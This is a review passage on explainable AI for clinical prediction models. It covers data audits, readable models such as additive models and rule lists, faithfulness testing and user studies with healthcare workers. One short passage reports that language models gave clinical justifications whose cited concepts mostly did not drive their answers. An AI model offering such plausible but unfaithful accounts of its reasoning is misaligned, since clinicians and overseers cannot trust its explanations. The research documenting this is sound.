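# Explaining clinical AI before, during and after model building: the methods and how they have been evaluated in healthcare

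## What does it mean to explain a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into an estimated diagnosis, a risk or a recommendation. Explaining the model means helping a person understand how it gets from the data to that output, either for one patient or in general. Some models are formulas that a person can work through with a calculator, but others contain millions of numbers, which nobody can follow by reading. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make such models understandable. Its methods apply to the data before anyone builds a model, to the model's design, or to the finished model.

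### Inputs, outputs and training

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability of a future event. A model's inputs, such as age, blood pressure, disease stage or measurements from a scan, are called predictors or features, and the quantity it estimates is called the outcome. Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures. Doctors use such estimates to decide on referrals, monitoring or treatment. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course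 of their illness, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images.

Developers train a model on the records of past patients whose outcome they already know. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters or weights, until the model's estimates lie as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, a long-established method, the whole model fits on one line:

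log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of the outcome, the x's are the patient's predictors and the b's are the weights learned during training. Each weight means the same thing for every patient. If the weight on "has asthma" were −0.5, asthma would multiply the odds of the outcome by about 0.61, whatever else was in the patient's record.

This procedure does not check whether a weight makes medical sense. Training tends to keep any pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data, because the pattern reduces the error. In the conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) retold what has become the field's standard example, in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors considered asthmatic patients to be in particular danger and treated them aggressively, which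 would explain why they did well in the records. It would be dangerous to use the model's rule to decide who can safely wait.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the paper behind the tutorial, traced the need for explanation to gaps of this sort, where developers give the algorithm an incomplete statement of what they want. Its clinical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. More data of the same kind does not close such a gap, but an explanation may reveal it.

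A doctor can spot an odd rule in a model with one line of weights by reading it. A deep neural network, which passes the data through many layers of simple arithmetic, may have millions of weights, and the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar point out in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that writing down a neural network's computation in full does not make it interpretable. A model is a black box in this sense when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output by inspecting it, even if nothing is hidden. A vendor who keeps the workings confidential adds a separate obstacle.

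Whether people can understand a model depends as much on its size as on its type. At the 2017 tutorial, the audience followed decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and clapped or stomped depending on where each one led. The first tree had three questions and the last had about twenty. The speaker then asked whether anyone could explain the last tree's overall logic.

### Before, during and after

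Kim and Doshi-Velez sorted the available methods by when they apply. Before building a model, one can plot and explore the data. During building, one can choose a form that people can read, such as a short list of rules, or impose a constraint, such as requiring that the estimated risk never fall as a certain predictor rises. After building, one can change an input and see how the output changes, fit a simple "mimic" model to the complicated model's predictions, or examine the inner layers of a neural network. *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a survey by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), called these three stages pre-model, in-model and post-model, and matched them to the existing terms "intrinsic" and "post hoc".

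| Family | What it makes understandable | Also called | A simple example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-model | The training data | No equivalent | A chart of death rates with and without asthma |
| In-model | The model's own computation | Intrinsic interpretability | A decision tree with three questions |
| Post-model | The behaviour of a finished model | Post hoc explanation | Raising one patient's blood pressure in the input to see how far the risk moves |

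The stage at which a method is applied limits what it can reveal. A chart of the pneumonia records can show that asthmatic patients died less often, but not whether a given model uses that fact. A readable model shows this directly. A post-model method uses a separate procedure to describe the model, and the description may be wrong.

Explanations also differ in scope. A doctor who wants to know why the model gave a patient a risk of 40% needs a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. The committee that bought the model needs a global explanation, which describes what the model relies on across all patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that global explanations suit scientific understanding and the search for bias, while local ones suit justifying a particular decision. Imrie and colleagues hold that clinicians need both, because a general understanding of a model does not explain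 its prediction for a particular patient.

Logistic regression provides both a global and a local explanation. The weights explain the model as a whole, and the products b₁x₁, b₂x₂ and so on show what each input contributes for one patient. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that a model with more than five parameters is unlikely to fit into a person's short-term memory. By that estimate, nearly every model in clinical use is too large for a global explanation in the strict sense of grasping the whole model at once. A local explanation may still be possible. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, gives the example of a very large decision tree, which is hard to comprehend as a whole although a person can trace an individual classification through it.

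Many post-model methods rely on the fact that a black box may behave in a complicated way across all patients but almost linearly for patients similar to a given one. A simple model of its behaviour near that patient can therefore be more accurate than a simple model of its behaviour across all patients, but it holds only for similar patients.

### Where the families overlap

Kim and Doshi-Velez warned on their own slides that the categories were "not mutually exclusive", and some common cases bear them out.

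A logistic regression with two hundred predictors is readable in form, but no doctor will read through all of its coefficients, and a hospital may well run a post-model method to pick out the five inputs that mattered most for a patient. Speith notes that supposedly readable models with many rules or parameters can become black boxes themselves and then need post hoc methods. Because a readable model can be given a post-model explanation, it is safer to apply the labels to explanations than to models.

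Attention weights are harder to classify as in-model or post-model. Some neural networks compute these numbers to set how much each part of the input counts in the next step. They are in-model because they are part of the model's own computation, but developers usually display them as a heat map, as they would the result of a post-model method. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything.

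A model trained to output its reasons along with its answer is harder still to classify. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into data, model and post hoc, and puts "joint prediction and explanation" under model, which is correct by timing. But *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output will resemble what a person would write, but nothing in the training guarantees that it matches how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the generator as an added post hoc component. Building it into the model would make it an in-model method, but would not make its explanations any more faithful to how the model decided. Today's language models raise the same difficulty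 because they write a diagnosis and its justification in one stream of text. In the tests reported in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19.2% of the symptom concepts that clinical models cited had driven the answer.

Søgaard (2021) criticised the scheme itself in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, a review of ten published taxonomies, including Carvalho and colleagues'. He found the division into pre-model, in-model and post-model methods redundant, because two of its classes merely rename intrinsic and post hoc. He also found it inconsistent, because pre-model methods do not refer to a model, so they cannot be local or global explanations of one and arguably do not explain models at all.

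Søgaard also objects to the older terms, "intrinsic" and "post hoc". Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small classifier fitted to the network's internal values to find out what information they carry. If they train the probe together with the network during the last round of training, it is unclear whether the probe is intrinsic or post hoc. In addition, "post hoc" means after a prediction for local methods but after training for global ones.

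Speith's review of eleven papers found similar problems in practice. Authors present overlapping categories as mutually exclusive and disagree about how to classify methods. In one taxonomy, the attribution method DeepLIFT is classed as perturbation-based, meaning it works by altering inputs, while another method, integrated gradients, is not. A different taxonomy reverses these classifications.

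These objections are sound when the scheme is used to classify methods, but they matter less when it is used as a timetable. A hospital developing a sepsis model has data before it has a model, and a model before it has explanations of particular alarms, and it can find out different things at each stage. Pre-model work is therefore worth including even if it explains no model. However, dividing the work into stages does not establish whether an explanation is correct.

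### Two senses of an "accurate" explanation

Two papers from 2020 appear to disagree about whether the fidelity of an intrinsically interpretable model needs to be verified. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, state that such a model's fidelity is guaranteed by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue, in effect, that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Much depends on how much of the model a person can read. If a doctor can work through the entire formula, the explanation is the computation itself, so its fidelity needs no separate check. When the readable part is one component of a larger network, as attention weights are, the guarantee does not extend to the rest.

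The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility underlies the dispute and is needed to interpret most of the evidence about explanations. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how correctly an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a clinician believes about the case. People call an explanation "accurate" in either sense, but both differ from the accuracy of the prediction.

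*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives a case where plausibility and faithfulness differ. Suppose a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. A heat map that highlights the background would score badly on plausibility, since there is no tumour there, but it would correctly show how the flawed classifier works. Now suppose a different method, applied to the same classifier, highlights the tumour. The radiologist would find this map convincing, but it would misrepresent what the classifier relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing judges who use predictions of reoffending, wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may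 be the worst case.

Faithfulness and plausibility are both useful to clinicians. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), which drew on a user study with clinicians, calls for explanations to be faithful so that users can learn when a model works and when it does not, and plausible so that they can judge whether a particular output is likely to be an error. Judging errors this way also requires faithfulness, because an implausible explanation is a reason to distrust the model only if it accurately describes the model.

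A doctor also cannot check an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model would not need the explanation. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites a related warning that asking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the black box's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

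Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment on the model. The commonest experiment is deletion. Let f(x) be the model's estimated probability for patient x, and T the set of inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Two differences then matter:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone)

A faithful explanation should have large comprehensiveness, because removing the inputs it marks as important changes the estimate, and sufficiency close to zero, because those inputs alone reproduce the estimate. Lago and colleagues describe other checks, one of which replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. Another check runs the explanation method on a transparent model, such as a decision tree, for which the correct explanation is known.

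Every such test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion assumes the inputs contribute independently of one another, which in medicine they often do not. Deletion also produces a record unlike any in the training data, and this alone may change the model's estimate. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tested commercial language models on medical reasoning, could not rule out that masking had this effect and treated a failed test as likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever pass for all tasks and inputs, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

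The order of testing also matters. Lago and colleagues recommend checking first that explanations stay stable under small changes to the image, then plausibility, then fidelity, and bringing in medical experts only after that, to save the experts' time. In this order, a faithful method applied to their own flawed classifier would fail the plausibility check and might not be tested further, even though it had exposed the flaw. Plausibility is therefore a reasonable filter only when there are other grounds for thinking that the model is sound.

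### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper also set out three levels for evaluating explanations, and later studies in medicine fit into them.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules or predictors in a model. The deletion and randomisation tests are also functionally grounded.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, correct or not. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what to change in the input to get a different output. Lay participants are cheaper than specialists and easier to recruit in large numbers.

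In application-grounded evaluation, experts perform the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and researchers measure whether they identify more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, how much an explanation from another person would have helped.

Evaluations higher on this scale require more resources but are more valid. According to the tutorial, a computed measure is easy to optimise but may not serve a real need. For example, the number of predictors alone doesn't show whether a model with five will save more patients than one with ten. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted researchers to rely on computed measures mainly where studies with people had already validated them. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 user studies in healthcare, most of them about post-model methods.

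The most expensive level of evaluation, however, is not the best for judging faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever its prediction is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlighted words, distrust the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the system reached its predictions. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate evidence, such as a trial with doctors for the first and a deletion test for the second.

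## What can be explained before a model is built?

Before training, there is no model for an explanation to be faithful or unfaithful to. Developers have only patients' records, and pre-model methods help people understand who is in them, what staff measured, and what the recorded outcome represents. Carvalho and colleagues count descriptive statistics, data visualisation and clustering among these methods, along with the use of few and intuitive predictors. Clinicians have expressed little interest in these methods, but some serious faults are easier to find at this stage than at any later one.

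### Counts, ranges and gaps

The simplest method is to summarise each predictor by its average, range and share of missing values, both overall and for groups such as women and men, or one hospital and another. The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which is often used for practice, holds the records of 768 women. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) chose it for *EXMOS*, a study with healthcare workers, partly because it contains abnormally many zeros. No living patient has a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, so these must be missing values recorded as zeros. A training algorithm treats them as extremely low readings.

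Counting also shows which groups of patients are small. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures. A group's representation rate is its size divided by the size of the largest group, and coverage is the minimum number of patients a group needs. In the paper's example, a dataset has 500 patients with mild disease, 150 with moderate and 250 with severe, so the representation rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the minimum is 200, the moderate group is too small. A model could do badly on that group and still have good overall accuracy.

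Missing values deserve a separate table. Staff order a test for a reason, so patients without a result often differ from those with one. Comparing the two groups' outcomes shows the difference.

### Maps and groups of patients

With fifty predictors, developers cannot look at every combination. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the predictors into a few new variables. The first component is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ that varies most from patient to patient, where the squared weights must add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. Plotting the first two components shows each patient as a point. If the points separate when developers colour them by hospital, the hospitals differ in their patients or in how they take measurements.

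A person can tell from a principal component's weights which predictors it combines. However, the direction in which patients vary most may be unrelated to the outcome. The result also depends on the units, because predictors with larger values tend to vary more. Developers therefore usually put all predictors on a common scale first.

Van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE (2008), short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up the readable formula in order to keep similar patients together. It converts the distances between patients into probabilities, where pᵢⱼ is high if patients i and j are close compared with the others around them. It then scatters the patients over a page, computes matching probabilities qᵢⱼ from their positions, and moves the points step by step to reduce this sum over all pairs:

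Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Two similar patients placed far apart on the map add a lot to the sum. For two very different patients, pᵢⱼ is almost zero, so the exact distance between them on the map hardly matters. Points close together are therefore usually similar patients, but the gap between two clusters does not measure how different the clusters are. The width of a cluster also means little, because the method adjusts what counts as "close" to how crowded each patient's surroundings are. The axes have no meaning. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that the method can even draw clusters from random numbers if the user sets it to consider only a few neighbours. A cluster of patients on such a map is therefore credible only if it also appears under other settings and in simple counts of the data.

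Clustering algorithms assign patients to groups. In k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the patients. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm returns k groups even if the patients don't fall into natural groups, so its groups are at best candidates for clinical subtypes.

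### Typical patients and the ones they leave out

The average of a cluster may not resemble any real patient. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) developed MMD-critic, which summarises a dataset by selecting real cases from it. It first picks typical cases, called prototypes, and then cases that the prototypes represent poorly, called criticisms.

The method needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two patients. For n patients x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is:

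MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity among all patients. The middle term, twice the average similarity between patients and prototypes, lowers the total when the prototypes resemble many patients. The last term, the average similarity among the prototypes, raises the total when they duplicate one another. MMD² shrinks as the prototypes better match the dataset as a whole.

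The algorithm starts with an empty list. At each step, it tries every candidate case and adds the one that reduces MMD² the most (*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, 2022).

Five invented patients are aged 50, 53, 56, 65 and 90. Their similarity falls in a straight line from 1 for patients of the same age to 0 for patients ten or more years apart, so the patients aged 50 and 53 have a similarity of 0.7. The average over all 25 pairings, including each patient with themselves, is 0.352.

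| Age | Average similarity to all five | MMD² as first prototype | MMD² as second prototype, next to 53 | Gap when 53 and 65 are the prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.512 | 0.302 | 0.07 |
| 53 | 0.48 | 0.392 | already chosen | already chosen |
| 56 | 0.44 | 0.472 | 0.282 | 0.04 |
| 65 | 0.22 | 0.912 | 0.152 | already chosen |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.952 | 0.172 | 0.20 |

The 53-year-old gives the lowest value, 0.352 − 2 × 0.48 + 1 = 0.392, and becomes the first prototype. The 56-year-old is the next most typical patient but is too similar to the first prototype to add much. Adding the 65-year-old lowers MMD² to 0.152, so this patient becomes the second prototype.

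To find criticisms, the algorithm computes a gap for each remaining patient:

gap(x) = | average similarity of x to all patients − average similarity of x to the prototypes |

The 90-year-old has an average similarity of 0.20 to the dataset and 0 to the prototypes. This gap of 0.20 is the largest, so this patient is the criticism. If the user asks for several criticisms, an extra term keeps them from all being alike. The criticism is useful to a doctor because it shows that a model trained on these records would have data from only one patient over 65, which the mean age of 62.8 does not reveal.

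Choosing one case at a time can miss the best combination. Gao's (2017) seminar slides on the method, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, restate a proof that the procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The proof requires different patients to have almost no similarity. For five patients, the limit on similarity is 1/162, far below the 0.7 in the example, so the guarantee does not apply there, although the procedure still finds the best pair.

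Kim and colleagues also ran a small pilot study. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which examples to annotate, participants classified most accurately when they saw prototypes and criticisms together. Criticisms can also expose patterns in image backgrounds. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied the method to a collection of everyday photographs, and many of the aeroplanes among the criticisms had a white background. The survey concluded that most aeroplanes in the collection appear against the sky, so a model could learn to recognise the sky instead of the aeroplane.

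Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classify prototypes and criticisms as post hoc methods, whereas Carvalho and colleagues classify MMD-critic, a method for finding them, as pre-model. Both classifications are defensible because the same procedure can run on raw records or on the values inside a trained network.

### Choosing and documenting the inputs

The predictors that developers choose limit what any later explanation can include. If a model receives a series of readings of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, an explanation can refer only to individual readings. If developers supply the rise in creatinine over 48 hours, which doctors use to diagnose acute kidney injury, the explanation can refer to that rise. Such feature engineering was the most common data method in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, used in ten of the 20 studies that applied data methods. Six summarised the dataset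 and four used knowledge graphs, which are networks of medical facts. Only one used exploratory data analysis, alongside feature engineering. But developers who prepare the inputs also decide what information to discard, and the model cannot recover it.

Documentation can record facts that a dataset doesn't show, such as why a hospital collected the data and which patients it left out. *Healthsheet* (2022) adapts the datasheet, a general questionnaire for documenting datasets, to health data. Its developers revised their first version through interviews with experts in health, machine learning and social research, then filled it in for three public datasets, including the intensive-care records of MIMIC-III, and noted gaps in the existing documentation. Alderman and colleagues published the STANDING Together recommendations in 2024, after an international consultation. Under the 29 recommendations,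 those who compile a dataset should report which groups it includes or lacks and what biases they know of, and those who use it should check how their model performs in the groups at risk. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, also require documentation.

People outside machine learning ask for this information. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, students, software developers and others. The nature of the data was among the topics participants mentioned most when asked open questions about transparency. In the ranking that followed, however, human review of automated decisions came first, with 84% of participants rating it critical. The participants were a small group of volunteers.

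### Faults that a finished model can hide

The choice of outcome can bias a model, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows. US health systems used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for medical need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, so they received lower scores than their illnesses warranted. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

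A faithful explanation of this algorithm might have looked harmless. It would have listed earlier costs, diagnoses and prescriptions, which do predict cost, and it would not have listed race, which was not an input. The problem was the choice of cost as the outcome to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by auditing a finished product, but cost can be plotted against the number of chronic conditions, separately for Black and White patients, before any model is built.

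Before training starts, a table of disease rates by hospital or scanner can show whether a model could use the source of an image as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined X-rays from different hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking these images by hospital alone gives an area under the curve of 0.861, which means that a random image with pneumonia would rank above a random image without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. The hospital can be recognised from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture, and trained image models do pick up shortcuts of this kind.

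In patient records, the shortcut may be a doctor's suspicion. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) analysed the laboratory tests of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test correlated with the patient's survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. A blood test in the middle of the night usually means that somebody was already worried about the patient. A model can score well on such records by detecting that worry, but it would then be least useful for patients whose doctors have not yet noticed a problem. An explanation that lists "lactate" as important may not make clear whether the model used the lactate level or the fact that someone measured it.

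### What a model could learn and what it did learn

As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the data in each of these cases show that a pattern was available to a model, but not that a particular model used it. Let s be 1 if an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung, let h be 1 if it comes from hospital A, and suppose that s and h agree for every patient in the training data. Two quite different models then make identical predictions for all of them:

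log(p / (1 − p)) = −1 + 2s

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1 + 2h

Developers cannot tell which of the two models training will produce by examining the data, or which one they have by testing it on more patients of the same kind. At hospital B, the first model gives a patient with a shadow a probability of 73%, and the second gives 27%. To find out which model they have, developers must read its formula or experiment on it.

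Data inspection is also limited to what people think to check. For example, they will compare hospitals only if they suspect that the hospital matters. A neural network may also use a faint texture in an X-ray that averages and maps of patient records do not capture.

### Studies with healthcare workers

Researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and their collaborators have tested data-centred explanations in a series of studies on diabetes risk. None of the studies had a comparison group without explanations, so they can show which explanations people prefer or work well with, but not whether explanations are better than none.

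*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard built around a logistic regression. A "patient summary" placed the patient's values on charts of the whole patient population and marked the recommended ranges in colour. Other panels showed how much each input contributed to the prediction and which changes would lower the predicted risk. The researchers interviewed 11 healthcare workers, then had 45 other healthcare workers and 51 patients use a revised version online. Of these 45 healthcare workers, 78% found the patient summary always useful, compared with 67% for the contributions and 60% for the suggested changes. Everyone saw all the panels, and the researchers did not test these differences statistically.

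The interviews give a reason to be careful with this preference. When asked why the system predicted a high risk, all 11 participants pointed to values above the recommended ranges. Health experts, not the model, had set those ranges. The participants' explanation of the patient's risk was plausible, but it may not have matched how the model calculated that risk.

The EXMOS study gave its 70 participants a harder task. They had 15 minutes to improve a diabetes model by changing its training data, for example by removing a predictor or excluding extreme values. Of the participants, 25 used a dashboard about the data, 27 used one about the model, and 18 used one that combined both. The combined group reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, and 89% of its members improved on the original model. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group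 did so, but these figures may be swapped, because 59.25% corresponds to 16 of 27 people and 40% to 10 of 25. The data and model groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Trust and understanding did not differ between the three groups, and the combined dashboard took more work to use. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since participants could try as many changes as time allowed and keep the version with the best test accuracy. Nearly all participants were under 30, and they came from the network of a single Slovenian university.

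Separate interviews with 30 healthcare workers help explain the results. Sixteen thought it was not enough to explain only the model. One participant, seeing the many zeros, suspected that "there's something wrong in the system" rather than with the patients. But 13 thought information about faults in the data mattered more to medical researchers than to people caring for patients.

Two studies from 2025 went further into repairing data. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, 35 healthcare workers looked for under-represented groups, directed an algorithm that generates artificial patient records to fill the gaps, and corrected the records it produced. Of them, 24 raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, 31 improved the representation of small groups, and nobody made either worse. The average result was also slightly better than that of an automatic search without medical knowledge. Those who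 raised the accuracy had made more corrections to diagnostic measurements, where clinical knowledge matters most. However, the dataset's overall quality score fell, mainly because the predictors became more strongly correlated.

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 healthcare workers the same combined dashboard. Half edited the data by hand, and 84% of them improved the model's accuracy. The other half chose from automatic corrections, and 67% of them improved it. Trust did not change significantly in either group. The difference in success rates may not come from control over the data alone, because the page of automatic corrections also explained each fault in the data and the page for editing by hand did not.

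Some participants were uneasy about changing medical data themselves, and with reason. *EXMOS* mentions that a healthcare worker might exclude patients over 80. This could raise the displayed accuracy but leave the model with no examples of these patients, whom a hospital may still expect it to assess.

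## What does a risk model that is readable by design show?

If a model's developers chose a form people can follow, people can read the model to find out which patterns it has picked up. They cannot determine this by looking at the data. For patient data in tables, the usual choices are logistic regression, generalised additive models, short decision trees, rule lists and points scores.

### One patient's risk, added up

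Suppose a logistic regression estimates the risk that a ward patient will need intensive care within a day. Its intercept, the starting value before any risk factors are added, is −3.0. A hypothetical patient is elderly, is breathing fast and has raised blood lactate, which can mean the tissues are short of oxygen.

| Term | Contribution | Running log-odds | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
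| Respiratory rate | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Lactate | +0.7 | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| Age | +0.4 | −1.0 | 26.9% |

The total is the logarithm of the odds, and one more step turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.0) ≈ 0.27

Nothing else enters the calculation, so the table is a complete and exact account of the prediction. A doctor can recalculate the risk for a patient whose lactate contributes nothing, which gives log-odds of −1.7 and a risk of 15%. The doctor can also see if the model has no term for something relevant, such as drugs the patient takes that suppress the immune system, and so know that the 27% was calculated without it.

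Percentages are harder to divide among the inputs than log-odds. A contribution of +0.7 doubles the odds for any patient, but it raises the risk from 4.7% to 9.1% for someone with no other risk factors and from 15.4% to 26.9% for this patient. In the table, lactate seems to add only about nine percentage points because it comes after respiratory rate and before age, whereas the log-odds contributions are the same in any order. A black box has no built-in sum of this kind, so post-model methods such as Shapley values have to construct one.

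### Curves instead of straight lines

Unless developers transform the inputs first, logistic regression makes every relationship a straight line on the log-odds scale, so each extra degree of body temperature adds the same amount. But patients are in danger at both ends of the temperature range. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

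The ward patient's +0.9 would then be the height of the respiratory-rate curve at that patient's rate. The contributions still add up, and the doctor reads them from graphs.

Statisticians have long fitted such curves with splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used many small decision trees instead. In outline, the algorithm starts with every curve flat at zero and computes each patient's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. It then fits a tiny tree to these errors using one predictor, such as age. If patients over 70 died more often than predicted, the tree splits there, and the algorithm raises the age curve slightly for ages over 70. It repeats this step for each predictor in turn, cycling through them all many times. Every tree in the age curve uses only age, so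 their sum is still a function of age and can be drawn on one graph.

The researchers refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The spread of those results gave rough error bars for each curve.

Some effects depend on two predictors together. After fitting a curve for each predictor, the algorithm looks for the pairs that would most reduce the remaining error and adds them as heat maps. Microsoft's open-source InterpretML software includes models of this design, called explainable boosting machines.

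### The asthma rule

The field's early pneumonia example comes from a mid-1990s project in which several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a system that learned readable rules from the same records produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

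According to the conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team's doctors thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern, because pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care and did well there. Caruana (2017) added in a keynote that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Their low risk therefore depended on care that they might lose if a hospital used the prediction to decide whom to admit.

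The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. It could have repaired this, for example by leaving out the asthma variable, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma. The repair there was to change one negative weight to zero or a positive value.

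Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 56 terms to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 predictors and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model's graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, and both may have the same cause as the asthma rule. A developer can delete such a graph or redraw it with a doctor's help. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall.

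Removing the asthma pattern from the model would probably make it look less accurate on the test patients, because the pattern holds for them too. Someone would also have to choose the correct value for asthma on medical grounds, since too few asthmatic patients went without intensive treatment to estimate it from the records. If asthma overlaps with chronic lung disease, the graph for chronic lung disease may include part of the asthma effect, and that part would remain after the asthma graph was deleted.

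### Short rules and points

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a doctor reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. An invented list for the ward might be: if lactate is above 4 and respiratory rate is above 30, high risk; otherwise, if age is above 80 and respiratory rate is above 25, high risk; otherwise, low risk. Such rules handle combinations of inputs easily, but a small change in one input can move a patient from low to high risk. For example, a 60-year-old with a respiratory rate of 32 is classed as low risk with a lactate of 3.9 and high risk with a lactate of 4.1.

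Older algorithms build trees and lists one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Newer ones search for the model that minimises

share of patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

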